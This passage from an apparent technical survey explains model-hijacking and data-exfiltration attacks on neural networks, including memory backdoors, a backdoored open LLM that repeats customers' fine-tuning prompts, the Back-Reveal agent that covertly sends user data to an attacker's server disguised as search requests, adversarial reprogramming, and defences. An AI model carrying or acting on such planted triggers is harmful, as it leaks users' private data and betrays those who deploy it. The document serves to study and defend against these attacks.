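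If the attacker can only send queries to the network, the leaked data has to come out through its answers. The attacker's code adds made-up pictures to the training set, for instance black squares with a single bright pixel, and gives each one a label that encodes a piece of the real training data. Training then proceeds as usual. Later, the attacker generates the same pictures again, sends them to the network and decodes the data from the labels it returns. Song and colleagues describe the result as a model trained on two tasks.

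One of their models classified faces as male or female, so each answer carried one bit. They rounded the brightness of each pixel to one of 16 levels, which takes four bits. A 50-by-50 greyscale picture has 2,500 pixels, so recovering it takes 10,000 queries. With 170,000 made-up pictures, three times the number of real ones, the network stored 17 complete faces. The recovered pixels were off by an average of 11.4 on a scale from 0 to 255, and accuracy on the original task fell from 97.4% to 96.9%.

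The attack recovered only 17 of 57,000 faces despite many queries, but it works even when the service returns nothing but a label. Song and colleagues observe that recovering even one medical image would be a serious breach.

### The transpose attack

An attacker who can get the weights can recover far more by running the network backwards. A fully connected layer multiplies its list of inputs by a table of weights. Turning the table on its side, which mathematicians call transposing it, gives a layer that accepts lists of the old output's length and returns lists of the old input's length. For example, a layer with three inputs and two outputs might have the weights

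$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\-1&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The forward pass turns $(1,2,0)$ into $(1,2,0)\,W=(0,6)$. The backward pass uses the same six numbers for a different computation, turning $(1,2)$ into $(1,2)\,W^{\top}=(2,5,3)$. It doesn't undo the forward pass, since it turns $(0,6)$ into $(0,18,6)$ rather than $(1,2,0)$.

Reversing the order of a classifier's layers and transposing each layer's weight matrix produces a second network. A digit classifier that takes in 784 pixels and returns ten scores becomes a network that takes in ten numbers and returns 784 pixels, so a classifier can contain a network that generates images. TrojanNet's secret network, which used rearranged weights, had to keep the same input and output sizes as the published one.

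Amit and colleagues train the two networks in alternation, taking one step to reduce the classification loss and then one to reduce the difference between the backward network's output and the picture it should reproduce.

#### An address for every picture

The backward network needs an input that tells it which picture to produce, and the attacker must be able to work out that input without a list from inside the protected environment. Amit and colleagues calculate it from the picture's number $i$ and its class $c$:

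$$I(i,c) = \text{Gray}(i) + E(c)$$

The first term is the number in Gray code, a way of counting in which neighbouring numbers differ in only one digit. With three digits that can each be 0, 1 or 2, ordinary counting goes from 002 to 010 and changes two digits, while Gray code goes from 002 to 012 and changes one. The second term moves each class to its own region. If there are three classes and the second has the offset $(0,3,0)$, the address of picture 3 in that class is $(0,1,2)+(0,3,0)=(0,4,2)$. The attacker can request every picture in turn by counting.

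Amit and colleagues wanted similar pictures to have nearby addresses so that the network could store their common features once. Their tests support the class offset more than the Gray code. For 10,000 digits in a convolutional network (the usual design for images, which scans a picture with small filters), Gray code reduced the average squared pixel error only from 0.026 to 0.024, while adding the offset reduced it to 0.014.

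#### How many pictures, and how good

A fully connected network stored all 60,000 MNIST training digits, and a convolutional network stored about a third of them. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network and a vision transformer (a newer design that processes a picture as a sequence of patches) each returned at least 5,000 recognisable photographs. Another transformer, trained to label attributes such as hats and glasses, returned about 21,000 portraits of 800 celebrities. When run backwards, it could produce a chosen photograph of a chosen person.

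Recognisable pictures may still be poor training data. Amit and colleagues trained new classifiers on the recovered pictures and compared them with classifiers trained on the same number of originals.

| Pictures | Network that stored them | Number | Accuracy from originals | Accuracy from recovered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 30,000 | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| MNIST | Convolutional | 30,000 | 98.4% | 86.0% |
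| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 2,048 | 66.4% | 34.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Transformer | 2,048 | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Transformer | 4,096 | 78.5% | 61.2% |
| Celebrity portraits | Transformer | 21,000 | 65.6% | 64.3% |

Amit and colleagues put the largest gap at 12.5 points in their text, but their CIFAR-10 rows include gaps of 17 and 32 points. Storing twice as many CIFAR-10 photographs in the transformer produced a slightly worse classifier, because the recovered photographs were less accurate. An attacker who wants usable data would do better to take a few thousand good pictures from each of several models. Amit and colleagues estimate that smuggling out all of CIFAR-10 this way would take 25 exported transformers.

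Storing pictures more accurately also lowered the transformer's accuracy on its original task. With 3,000 photographs stored, the best address scheme halved the pixel error compared with plain counting, but the transformer then classified 81.1% of new photographs correctly instead of 84.4%. The digit network's accuracy stayed at about 98% under every scheme. Storing more pictures sometimes seemed to improve the original task, but Amit and colleagues attribute this to longer training. They assume that a research platform would let out a model with an accuracy of only about 60%, so an attacker there could sacrifice much more accuracy.

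The backward network performs a full second task, with its own inputs, outputs and correct answers. But the attacker needs the weights to run it, as with TrojanNet. An online service runs its network only forwards, and queries can't make it run backwards.

### Memory backdoors

Luzon and colleagues removed that restriction. In their attack, which they call a memory backdoor, the network runs forwards as usual, and the attacker puts the address in the picture they submit. Tampered training code adds a second loss that measures how far the network's output is from the stored data, and weights it a hundred times as heavily as the first.

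A classifier's output is much smaller than a picture, so the attacker retrieves each picture in pieces. A classifier with a hundred labels returns a hundred raw scores, enough to give the brightness of one colour in a patch of 10 by 10 pixels. Nine patches cover most of a CIFAR-100 photograph, and each patch needs one query each for red, green and blue, so one photograph takes 27 queries.

#### One address worked through

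Suppose the attacker wants the red part of patch 4 in picture 110 of class 33, counting everything from zero. The query is a mostly black image with four marks:

| Part of the address | Value | Mark in the query image |
|---|---|---|
| Class | 33 | One green square in the 34th position from the top left |
| Picture | 110 | Red squares that spell 110 in Gray code, 1011001 |
| Patch | 4 | A blue block over the centre of the image, where patch 4 lies |
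| Colour | 0 (red) | A bright bottom row in the red channel |

The service processes this image like any other and returns its hundred scores. Arranged in ten rows of ten, the scores are the red brightness values at the centre of the stored photograph, though they are meaningless as scores for labels. The attacker then moves the blue block through the other eight positions and repeats the process for the green and blue brightness values.

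The attacker doesn't need to know how many pictures the network holds. Addresses beyond the last stored picture return noise, so the attacker can try addresses in order until the noise begins. This also helps the attacker tell real training examples from invented ones, though Luzon and colleagues concede that it isn't a guarantee.

This attack works only if the service returns raw scores, or probabilities from which the attacker can estimate them. A service that returns only the top label would defeat it, though not Song and colleagues' slower attack. A classifier with few labels also leaks less per query. With ten labels, as in the photo sorter, a patch can be at most 3 by 3 pixels, so a colour photograph takes about 300 queries. When Luzon and colleagues used patches of that size on the hundred-label classifier, the recovered pictures were much worse.

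Anyone who inspected the query images would notice how odd they look, so Luzon and colleagues also tried hiding the address in the top row of pixels of an ordinary photograph. This worked moderately well on transformers but badly on convolutional networks.

They list poisoned data as another way to plant a memory backdoor, but they used altered code in their vision experiments. It's hard to see how poisoned pictures alone could plant one in a classifier, since each training example comes with a label, not a hundred brightness values.

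#### Results for vision models

The table shows results on CIFAR-100 with the more visible marks. Structural similarity compares a recovered picture with the original, and a value of 1 means they are identical.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Pictures stored | Accuracy with backdoor | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic convolutional | 61.1% | 100 | 61.5% | 0.83 |
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 65.2% | 200 | 63.3% | 0.72 |
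| Vision transformer | 71.4% | 2,000 | 61.9% | 0.98 |
| Vision transformer | 71.4% | 5,000 | 62.2% | 0.92 |

The convolutional networks lost little accuracy but stored at most 200 of the 50,000 training pictures. The transformer stored thousands but lost more than nine percentage points of accuracy. Most of that loss seems to come from adding the second task at all, since accuracy was no lower with 5,000 pictures than with 2,000. With 12,000 pictures, accuracy was still about 61%, but similarity fell to about 0.74. On a face dataset with 400 people, storing 5,000 pictures lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

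The transformer lost nine points of accuracy, far more than the half-point the hijacked photo sorter lost, though Luzon and colleagues describe it as maintaining "good classification accuracy". An owner with no clean model to compare it with might not recognise the cause, but could well reject the model for performing badly.

The attack did better on a network that marks regions in brain scans. Such a network's output is as large as its input, so it can return whole images instead of patches. The network stored its entire dataset of about 3,000 scan images, and its score on the original task fell by about 4%.

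#### Results for language models

A language model can already output text of any length, so it can return a whole stored example at once. Luzon and colleagues fine-tuned T5-flan-large, a fairly small model with 783 million weights, using code that mixed the stored examples into every batch. Each example has its own address, a fixed phrase followed by an eight-character code, and querying the model with that address retrieves the example.

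When the training data consisted of programming problems, the model reproduced about 96% of the stored programs, even when it stored 10,000. GPT-4o, a larger language model, judged whether each program matched the original. Luzon and colleagues call this a test of functional equivalence, but they asked GPT-4o only whether the two programs were similar. The model's accuracy on ordinary programming tasks fell from 31% to 28%.

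General instructions and answers were much harder to recover. The outputs were near-perfect for only 20% to 27% of the stored texts, and met the looser standard for a good reconstruction for 29% to 37%. These tests compare meaning, so even a near-perfect output may differ in wording from the original. Luzon and colleagues report extracting 5,000 samples from this dataset, but by their own measure only about 1,350 were near-perfect.

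### Extracting a customer's fine-tuning data

In the attacks above, the attacker's code runs while the network learns the confidential data. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe an attacker who finishes working on the model before that data arrives. The attacker publishes an open language model, which a company fine-tunes on private examples using its own untampered code. The company then offers the fine-tuned model to the public, and the attacker, as an ordinary user, gets it to repeat those examples.

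Each fine-tuning example consists of a prompt, such as a customer's question, and a good response. The attack recovers the prompts. Zhang and colleagues argue that the prompts are more valuable than the responses, because anyone who has the prompts can get responses from another strong model.

Before releasing the model, the attacker trains it to follow a secret instruction to repeat a training prompt that begins with a given word, or to refuse if there is none. At this stage, the correct answers come from the attacker's data. When a company fine-tunes the model on its own prompts, the model memorises some of them, and the same instruction then makes it repeat those. In the experiments, more than 99% of the company's prompts were absent from the attacker's data, so the model wasn't just repeating what it had learned from the attacker.

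This attack combines both kinds of memorisation. The attacker deliberately plants a way to retrieve the training data, but the model memorises that data by accident during the company's own training. The attack depends on several popular fine-tuning programs computing the loss on prompts as well as responses by default, which trains the model to predict both.

Zhang and colleagues tested four models with between 3 and 32 billion weights, each fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. To score an output $r$ against a real prompt $x$, they count the tokens in their shared beginning $p$:

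$$\text{match ratio} = \frac{2\,|p|}{|x|+|r|}$$

If both texts have 20 tokens and the first 10 agree, the ratio is 0.5. When the attacker knew the opening words, the ratio usually averaged between 0.2 and 0.5 across all outputs, so a typical output starts correctly and then diverges from the original. But the attacker can query the model many times. In the best realistic case, where the attacker had to guess the opening words, the outputs included exact copies of 76.3% of the company's prompts. When the attacker knew every opening word, the figure rose to 94.9%. Larger models leaked more than smaller ones from the same family.

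Some training data would leak even without an attack. In one comparison using a model with 7 billion weights, the planted instruction recovered 39.6% of the prompts exactly, while the same instruction recovered 9.1% from a model without the planted training. The planted training did not measurably harm the models' general abilities.

The attack takes many queries. Guessing opening words is practical because a few are so common. The fifty most frequent in public collections begin 88.5% of the prompts in one test dataset and 96.4% in the other. But Zhang and colleagues drew 2,000 outputs for each word they kept, or up to 100,000 for fifty words, to recover at most 5,000 prompts. Strict usage limits would slow this down considerably. The attacker must also pick out the exact copies from many more near misses, although real prompts tend to recur among the outputs.

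Repeating training prompts on demand is a second task because the company never asked for it, the answers can be right or wrong, and the right answers change with the data. An ordinary backdoor would keep giving the response its maker chose in advance, even if the data changed.

### Agents that send out user data

A language model agent can also leak data through its tools, which are programs that search the web, look up stored notes or send requests to other computers. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, present an attack called Back-Reveal, in which the attacker publishes a model fine-tuned as an assistant for a particular group, such as people caring for Alzheimer's patients. When a user's question contains certain ordinary terms from that field, the agent answers it but also looks up what it has stored about the user and sends this to the attacker's server in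 what looks like a search request.

Back-Reveal takes data about current users, not training data, and the attacker plants an action within the first task. The agent's job already includes looking up notes and sending search requests, and the fine-tuning only determines when it does so and where the requests go. The boundary with model hijacking is not sharp, since TrojanStego also copies users' secrets. However, TrojanStego's model had to learn a new skill, writing fluent text in a code, whereas Back-Reveal's agent mostly uses tools it could already operate.

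Zhang and Pei tested three models with 7 to 20 billion weights on made-up user profiles. The agent carried out the planted sequence in 94.3% to 98.8% of the conversations that contained the chosen terms. When the trigger was a single term, it also did so in about 1% of unrelated conversations. Requiring two or more terms cut this to 0.3% or less. Scores on a general conversation benchmark fell by less than 1%.

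The attacker's server can also word its replies so that the agent draws more details out of the user. Zhang and Pei estimate that five exchanges would reveal about 7.8 of ten personal details if the user always cooperated, but 2.6 if each exchange had a 50% chance that the user would continue and the attack would stay active. They calculated these figures from the success rates of single steps and call them an upper bound. Their published formula gives only 5.2 to 6.5 details for a fully cooperative user, so the upper bound is uncertain.

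## Repurposing a model without poisoning it

To hijack the photo sorter, the outsider had to get thousands of disguised digits into its training set. Some attackers can skip that step and use a network as its owner trained it. They either add something to each picture that steers the network toward the hidden task, or read more from the network's scores than the owner meant to reveal.

### One frame for every picture

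*Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) introduced the first approach to repurposing a model without poisoning it, three years before Salem and colleagues described model hijacking. The targets were six networks that sort photographs into ImageNet's thousand categories. The attacker puts a small picture, such as a handwritten digit, at the centre of a larger image and surrounds it with a frame of coloured pixels that is the same for every digit. The attacker then uses a private table to translate the network's answers into digits, with "tench" meaning 0, "goldfish" meaning 1, and so on through the first ten ImageNet labels.

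To find the frame, the attacker needs the network's weights and a set of labelled digits. The network receives the image

$$X_{adv} = \tilde{X} + \tanh(W \odot M)$$

where $\tilde{X}$ is the digit padded with zeros to full size, $W$ holds the numbers that the attacker adjusts, and $M$ is a mask that is 0 over the digit and 1 everywhere else. The tanh function keeps every frame pixel between −1 and 1, the range of an ordinary image in these networks. The attacker then looks for

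$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W}\Big(-\log P\big(h_g(y)\mid X_{adv}\big) + \lambda \|W\|_F^2\Big)$$

Here $y$ is the digit's true value and $h_g(y)$ is the ImageNet label that stands for it. The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss, and the second discourages large values in $W$. This works like ordinary training, except that the algorithm adjusts the frame while the network's weights stay fixed. With a 28-by-28 digit in a 299-by-299 image, the frame has about 266,000 adjustable numbers. After finding a frame that works, the attacker only has to paste each new digit into it, send the image through the network and look up which digit the predicted label stands for.

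It may seem odd that a fixed frame can change how a network handles the picture inside it. In a purely linear network it couldn't, as Elsayed and colleagues point out, because the frame would add the same amount to the output whatever the picture showed. But most networks contain units that output zero when their input is negative, and a frame can switch such units off. Take a tiny network with one picture pixel $x$ and one frame pixel $f$:

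$$N = \max(0,\; 2x+f) - \max(0,\; 2x+3f)$$

When $f$ is 0, the two units cancel, so $N$ is 0 whether $x$ is 1 or −1. When $f$ is −1, the second unit stays off for both values of $x$, and $N$ is 1 if $x$ is 1 and 0 if $x$ is −1. The output now depends on the picture, although the weights haven't changed.

The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the six networks.

| Hidden task | Lowest | Highest |
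|---|---|---|
| Counting one to ten squares | 97.6% | 99.99% |
| Handwritten digits | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| Handwritten digits with shuffled pixels | 96.8% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 objects | 58.6% | 69.1% |
| Handwritten digits, untrained networks | 10.3% | 93.3% |

The method worked even when the digits' pixels were shuffled in a fixed order, which makes them look nothing like photographs, so it doesn't depend on a resemblance between the two tasks. Objects were much harder to classify than digits. Even the best reprogrammed network was about 20 percentage points less accurate on them than Salem and colleagues' clean ResNet18.

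A digit in a large patterned frame is conspicuous. Elsayed and colleagues also tried smaller and fainter frames, and hid both the frame and a shuffled digit inside an ordinary photograph. These versions worked, but less accurately.

An attacker can learn an adversarial program from queries alone, though later hijacking papers tend to treat the need for the model's weights as the method's main weakness. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (2018) does this for text. The attacker can't change words by small amounts, so they learn a rule for replacing them. They try replacements, check whether the classifier's label is right for the hidden task, and reinforce the rules that succeed. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) notes that reprogramming by query can beat fine-tuning when data is scarce, which makes it useful for honest purposes too. Learning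 this way presumably takes a great many queries before the first useful one, and a model host might notice them.

### When reprogramming fails

In *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails* (2021), Zheng, Feng and colleagues expected a network that reads handwritten Chinese digits to be easy to reprogram for Arabic digits, but the reprogramming failed almost completely. They then tested fourteen combinations of network, original task and hidden task. The table shows the seven that used AlexNet, an older image classifier.

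| Trained on | Hidden task | Accuracy | Alignment before | Alignment after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Chinese digits | 97.2% | 19.3% | 19.4% |
| ImageNet | Arabic digits | 90.1% | 29.0% | 18.8% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 objects | 46.0% | 13.6% | 11.3% |
| Arabic digits | Chinese digits | 49.1% | 14.5% | 9.1% |
| Chinese digits | Arabic digits | 21.8% | 92.1% | 5.3% |
| Nothing | Arabic digits | 20.5% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
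| Nothing | Chinese digits | 28.7% | 6.7% | 6.4% |

The last two columns come from their explanation. For each picture, the gradient $g_i$ lists which changes to the frame would lower the loss. Since one frame has to serve every picture, it can only help as far as those changes agree. Zheng and colleagues measure the agreement by comparing the average gradient $g$ with the individual ones:

$$r = \frac{\|g\|_1}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|g_i\|_1}$$

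Suppose two pictures have gradients $(3,-1)$ and $(1,1)$. The absolute values of their components add up to 4 and 2, which average 3. The average gradient is $(2,0)$, whose absolute values add up to 2, so the alignment is 2/3. The second components cancel out because the two pictures require opposite changes there.

Across all fourteen combinations, alignment measured after the search for a frame correlated with accuracy at 0.98. Alignment measured before the search didn't predict success, and the network that read Chinese digits had by far the highest value in the table but one of the worst results. Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, object that the later measure can't be used for prediction, since an attacker who can calculate it already knows whether the attack works.

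Zheng and colleagues conclude that reprogramming works best on a large network trained on a large, varied dataset, when the hidden task is simple. Their successful tests were slightly easier than a real attack, because they compared only the ten ImageNet scores they had assigned to the hidden task and ignored the other 990. A service that returned only its top label might return one of those 990, which would have no meaning in the hidden task.

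Researchers also disagree about how much the original training matters. Elsayed and colleagues found that most untrained networks were hard to reprogram, but suspected that badly scaled weights might be the reason. Englert and Lazić support that suspicion by showing that, with suitable starting values in the batch normalisation layers, untrained versions of six standard designs could read digits nearly as accurately as the trained networks in the earlier study. They also prove that a frame can reprogram certain two-layer networks with random weights by suppressing the units that push the output towards the wrong answer, much as in the two-pixel example. However, they prove that training these networks for a long time on some easily separated datasets can make reprogramming fail, because the units become too similar. A network may therefore be reprogrammable just because its units are varied,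 even if it has learned nothing useful for the hidden task.

### Reading a second answer from the scores

SnatchML, the attack by Ghorbel and colleagues, changes neither the model nor the picture. The attacker collects at least one reference picture for each hidden class, runs them through the model and records the output. A new picture gets the class of the reference with the most similar output:

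$$\hat{y}(x) = \ell_p, \qquad p = \arg\min_i\; \delta\big(\zeta(x_i),\, \zeta(x)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a reference picture with label $\ell_i$, $\zeta$ is whatever the attacker can read from the model, and $\delta$ is a distance measure.

Suppose an emotion recogniser returns scores for "happy", "sad" and "angry". The attacker's picture of Ann gets $(4.0, 1.0, 0.5)$ and the one of Ben gets $(2.5, 2.0, 1.5)$. A new photograph gets $(3.8, 1.3, 0.4)$. The model labels all three "happy", so the label doesn't distinguish Ann from Ben. But the new scores are 0.37 from Ann's and 1.84 from Ben's, so the attacker concludes that the photograph shows Ann.

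In one variant, $\zeta$ is the full list of raw scores, which an outsider could get from a service that returns them. In the other, $\zeta$ is the output of an internal layer, which can be read only with access to the running model. The second variant suits an owner who secretly misuses a vendor's model and can truthfully say that nobody has altered it.

#### From one facial attribute to another

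Ghorbel and colleagues trained networks to estimate age, gender or ethnicity from a face, then tried to infer the other two attributes. These are the results for a small convolutional network. The last column gives the results for a network openly trained on both tasks.

| Trained for | Inferred | Random guess | From scores | From internal features | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Gender | 50% | 61.2% | 62.6% | 87.5% |
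| Age | Ethnicity | 20% | 38.4% | 39.7% | 75.4% |
| Gender | Age group | 16.6% | 32.2% | 40.7% | 66.9% |
| Gender | Ethnicity | 20% | 27.4% | 31.0% | 76.6% |
| Ethnicity | Age group | 16.6% | 36.9% | 42.0% | 66.8% |
| Ethnicity | Gender | 50% | 54.9% | 55.6% | 87.4% |

All of these results beat a uniform random guess, but that is a weak baseline when some groups are larger than others. If 40% of the faces belonged to one ethnic group, always naming that group would beat every ethnicity result here except that of the network trained on both tasks. The outputs seem to carry some information about the other attributes, though much less than a purpose-built classifier would extract.

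Other tasks gave better results. A network trained only to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays separated viral from bacterial cases with 76.4% accuracy, based on its two scores. Two other designs reached 54.4%. For identifying forty people with an emotion recogniser, where random guessing would get 2.5%, the paper's text reports more than 60% accuracy with two of the four designs. A later table, apparently for the same two, gives 56.4% and 47.9% from internal features, and 31.9% and 23.2% from scores.

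Accuracy reached 100% on nine celebrities, but that test was unusually easy. Ghorbel and colleagues made the emotional faces by running neutral photographs through an image generator, and the attacker used those same neutral photographs as references. The attack therefore only had to match edited pictures with their originals.

Measuring distances is also a crude way to read the outputs. Ghorbel and colleagues raised the accuracy of identifying people through the small emotion recogniser from 29% to 84% by instead training a second network for the hidden task, which takes more labelled data.

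#### Excess capacity or plain similarity

Ghorbel and colleagues' main explanation is excess capacity, which may let a network learn features that its task doesn't call for, such as whether someone wears glasses. As evidence, they varied the width of four designs from a quarter to two and a half times the normal size. Wider networks generally gave away more about identity, with gains of about 13% for the small convolutional network and 6% for MobileNet, but some designs hardly changed. (They also propose smaller networks as a defence.)

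This explanation doesn't cover hidden tasks unrelated to the original one. A ResNet18 trained on ImageNet classified handwritten digits with 91% accuracy from its scores, and networks trained on heart recordings identified spoken digits about a quarter of the time, compared with a tenth by chance. Ghorbel and colleagues suggest that this is possible because even a network with random weights tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs.

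Their own test of an untrained network suggests that this may account for much of the effect on faces too. The network identified people in the emotion dataset with 47% accuracy from scores and 67% from internal features, against 1.1% for random guessing. When trained on emotions, the same design reached 29.8% and 32.9% in one table, and just over 40% in another experiment. If an untrained network does at least as well, the emotion recogniser need not have learned anything about identity. The dataset consists of video clips, so some queries may also be nearly identical to their references.

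Comparing the raw pixels, without a network, would show how much the model contributes. Matching each handwritten digit to the closest picture in MNIST's training set is right about 97% of the time, so an attacker who has the pictures gains little from somebody else's model. SnatchML matters more when the attacker has the model's scores but not the pictures. For example, a shop might delete its camera images and keep only the emotion scores, believing they are anonymous. Anyone who had those scores and could run reference photographs through the same model might then identify some of the customers.

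Accuracy also depends on how much of the output the attacker sees. With networks that return a thousand ImageNet scores, accuracy fell when the attacker saw only the highest ten or the highest one, but changed little once they saw the highest hundred.

### A federated attack that leaves training alone

In federated learning, every participant receives copies of the shared model, which an attacker can use to prepare inputs. *Model Hijacking Attack in Federated Learning* presents a method called HijackFL, in which the attacker takes part in training without poisoning it. They train on their share of the original data like everyone else and send the server honest updates, so the final model and its accuracy on the original task are the same as they would have been without the attack.

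The preparation happens on the attacker's own computer. For each hidden class, the attacker computes one pattern, called a cloak, and mixes it half and half with the picture. In the photo sorter's terms, the cloak for 7 should make the network answer "horse" when the picture is a 7 and "truck" when it is any other digit. The attacker finds the cloak $\delta_h$ for class $h$ by minimising

$$d\big(\Phi(x_h \oplus \delta_h),\, \Phi_y\big) + \lambda\, d\big(\Phi(x_{\bar h} \oplus \delta_h),\, \Phi_{y^*}\big)$$

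where $x_h$ is a picture of that class, $x_{\bar h}$ is a picture of another class, $\oplus$ is the mixing, and $\Phi$ gives the network's internal features. $\Phi_y$ and $\Phi_{y^*}$ are features that the network assigns to "horse" and "truck" with near-certainty.

Each cloak thus turns the network into a test for one digit. Since the attacker doesn't know which digit a new picture shows, they have to submit it once with every cloak, read the probabilities and pick the strongest match. That takes nine or ten queries per picture. (Reserving "truck" for rejections leaves nine labels for hidden classes.)

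In the experiments, 50 participants trained a model over 200 rounds, with five taking part in each. The attacker computed the cloaks at round 150 and used them on the final model. The table gives the success rates for two network designs.

| Original task | Hidden task | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Nine digits | 92.8% | 59.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Nine traffic signs | 75.5% | 50.6% |
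| TinyImageNet, 100 classes | Ten digits | 79.8% | 61.6% |
| TinyImageNet, 100 classes | Ten traffic signs | 67.3% | 58.1% |

Cloaks computed earlier in training did worse, because the model changed more before the attacker used them.

The paper also reports attempts to hijack the same models with poisoned data or poisoned updates, which had success rates of only 5% to 22%. But the poisoning seems to have taken place only around round 150, and the fifty rounds of honest updates that followed could have erased its effect. A participant who poisoned every round in which the server selected them might do much better.

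A single cloak for all classes, as in adversarial reprogramming, scored only 11% to 12%. The test was much less favourable than Elsayed and colleagues' experiments. Its images were 32 pixels wide instead of 299, and the search for a cloak ran for 100 iterations, compared with at least 60,000 steps for their digit frames. The failure is consistent with Zheng and colleagues' finding that small images and simple original tasks make reprogramming harder.

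The method relies on federated training only to give the attacker the model's weights. Someone who downloaded a published model could compute cloaks for it in the same way, and no later training rounds would change the model.

### What each method requires

The table compares these methods with the poisoning attack on the photo sorter. The success rates come from different networks and datasets, so they don't rank the methods.

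| Method | Influence on training | What the attacker must see | Queries per picture | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salem and colleagues, poisoned data | Adds thousands of examples | The top label | 1 | 99% on digits, 73.7% on portraits |
| Elsayed and colleagues, one frame | None | The weights, then the top label | 1 | 95–98% on digits, 59–69% on objects |
| Ghorbel and colleagues, scores | None | All or most scores | 1, plus 1 per reference picture | 91% on digits, 61% on gender |
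| Ghorbel and colleagues, features | None | An internal layer | 1, plus 1 per reference picture | 93% on digits, 63% on gender |
| *Model Hijacking Attack in Federated Learning* | Honest updates only | The weights late in training, then the scores | 9 or 10 | 59–93% on digits, 51–75% on signs |

If a company kept every training picture, checked every label and proved that its weights came from that data, it could rule out the disguised digits. But someone with a copy of the weights could still compute a frame, and someone who sees the scores could still match faces. (People disagree about whether such an unaltered model should be called backdoored.) Ghorbel and colleagues apply the same argument to regulation such as the EU's AI Act. In their reading, the Act grades a model's risk by the task it was trained for, on the assumption that the model is unlikely to have learned another.

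The company can limit these uses by keeping the model's weights secret and returning only a label. Nobody can then match scores, and anyone who wants to reprogram the model must work by trial and error. That is much harder with a small network that classifies ten kinds of object than with one that classifies a thousand. An attacker who has already poisoned the training data still needs only one query and one label.

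## Detecting and removing a hidden task

To stop an attacker who has poisoned the training data, the owner has to find the poisoned examples, find the hidden task in the finished model, or recognise the attacker's queries. The company that trained the photo sorter can try all three, because it has the data, the weights and the queries. A customer who downloaded the finished model never sees the training data, and a model host may have only a log of queries and answers.

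Most of the test results below come from papers that present an attack. These researchers chose which defences to test, often borrowed them from work on backdoors, and had little reason to adapt them to hidden tasks. A defence's failure in such a paper is therefore weaker evidence than a failure in an independent test. Shi and colleagues write that no dedicated defences against model hijacking exist yet, although Ghorbel and colleagues had already proposed two against their own attack.

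### Checking the training data

An owner could start by checking the labels, because only about one disguised digit in ten has a label that fits the photograph hiding it. The owner could train a second classifier on photographs from a trusted source and flag every training picture whose label it disagrees with. Suppose this classifier is right 89.7% of the time, like Salem and colleagues' clean network, and the outsider has added 10,000 digits to 50,000 photographs. It would wrongly flag about 5,150 photographs. It would also flag about 9,000 digits if it classifies each one by the photograph hiding it. Deleting everything flagged would remove about a tenth of the good data and leave about 1,000 digits, whose labels happen to fit the photographs hiding them.

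Salem and colleagues did not test this check. If the trusted collection were small, the second classifier would be less accurate and raise more false alarms. The check would also fail if the attacker hid every digit in a photograph that matched its label, as one of the Osmosis Distillation algorithms does.

Shi and colleagues looked for differences in features instead. They plotted the outputs of a hijacked network's second-to-last layer in two dimensions, for both poisoned and ordinary distilled pictures. The two sets of points were thoroughly mixed, so the researchers concluded that a victim could hardly find the hidden task by analysing features. But in a ResNet18 that layer outputs 512 numbers per picture, and sets that overlap in two dimensions may still be easy to separate using all 512.

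#### Filtering odd sentences

Si and colleagues tested a text filter, ONION, on 1,000 clean translations and 1,000 poisoned ones that carry their stopword code. ONION uses a language model to measure how much more natural a sentence becomes when one word is removed. Its designers meant it to delete suspicious words, but Si and colleagues averaged the scores over each sentence and flagged sentences whose average was above a threshold.

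| Threshold | Poisoned translations flagged | Clean translations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| −0.27 | 97.1% | 94.8% |
| −0.12 | 94.9% | 88.6% |
| 0.01 | 84.9% | 72.3% |
| 0.066 | 77.2% | 51.1% |

They conclude that their attack can bypass the filter, and the filter is certainly a poor detector. The full training set had 63,450 poisoned pairs among about 4.5 million, so even at the highest threshold only about one flagged pair in fifty would be poisoned.

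The filter might still weaken the attack, because at the highest threshold it would leave about 14,500 poisoned pairs. When Si and colleagues poisoned the translator with 15,863 pairs, the attack success rate was 61.4%, compared with 84.6% for the full number and 50% for guessing. But the owner would lose half of the clean data, and poisoned pairs would make up a larger share of the remaining data. Si and colleagues did not retrain a translator on the filtered data, so nobody knows how much worse it would do at either task.

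#### Adding clean data

An owner who has downloaded a distilled dataset can dilute it with real pictures, but in Shi and colleagues' tests the hidden task didn't weaken much until real pictures made up more than 70% of the mix. Accuracy on the original task began to improve noticeably at the same point, so this defence doesn't reduce accuracy, but the owner has to collect the real data and loses much of the time that distillation was supposed to save. The 70% figure doesn't carry over to other attacks. The photo sorter learned its hidden digits well from a training set that was 83% real photographs, probably because the remaining 17% still contained 10,000 digits.

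#### Reading the training code

None of these checks helps if the attacker has altered the code to add poisoned examples during training, because those examples never appear in the stored data. Removing duplicates from a dataset is a common precaution against memorisation, but Luzon and colleagues point out that it can't stop their memory backdoor when the code adds the repeated examples this way.

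According to Amit and colleagues, the most effective protection against the transpose attack is to read the code before running it. This takes time and skill, especially on a platform where many researchers bring their own code. A second training objective is also hard to recognise, because many legitimate programs pass over the same weights several times and an attacker can make the code hard to read.

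### Limiting what the model learns

An owner who can't find the poison can try to train in a way that makes it harder to learn from. One such method is differentially private training, or DP-SGD, which limits how much any single example can influence the weights. At each step it shortens every example's gradient $g_i$ to a maximum length $C$, adds random noise, and averages over the $B$ examples in the batch:

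$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|_2}\right) + \text{noise}\right)$$

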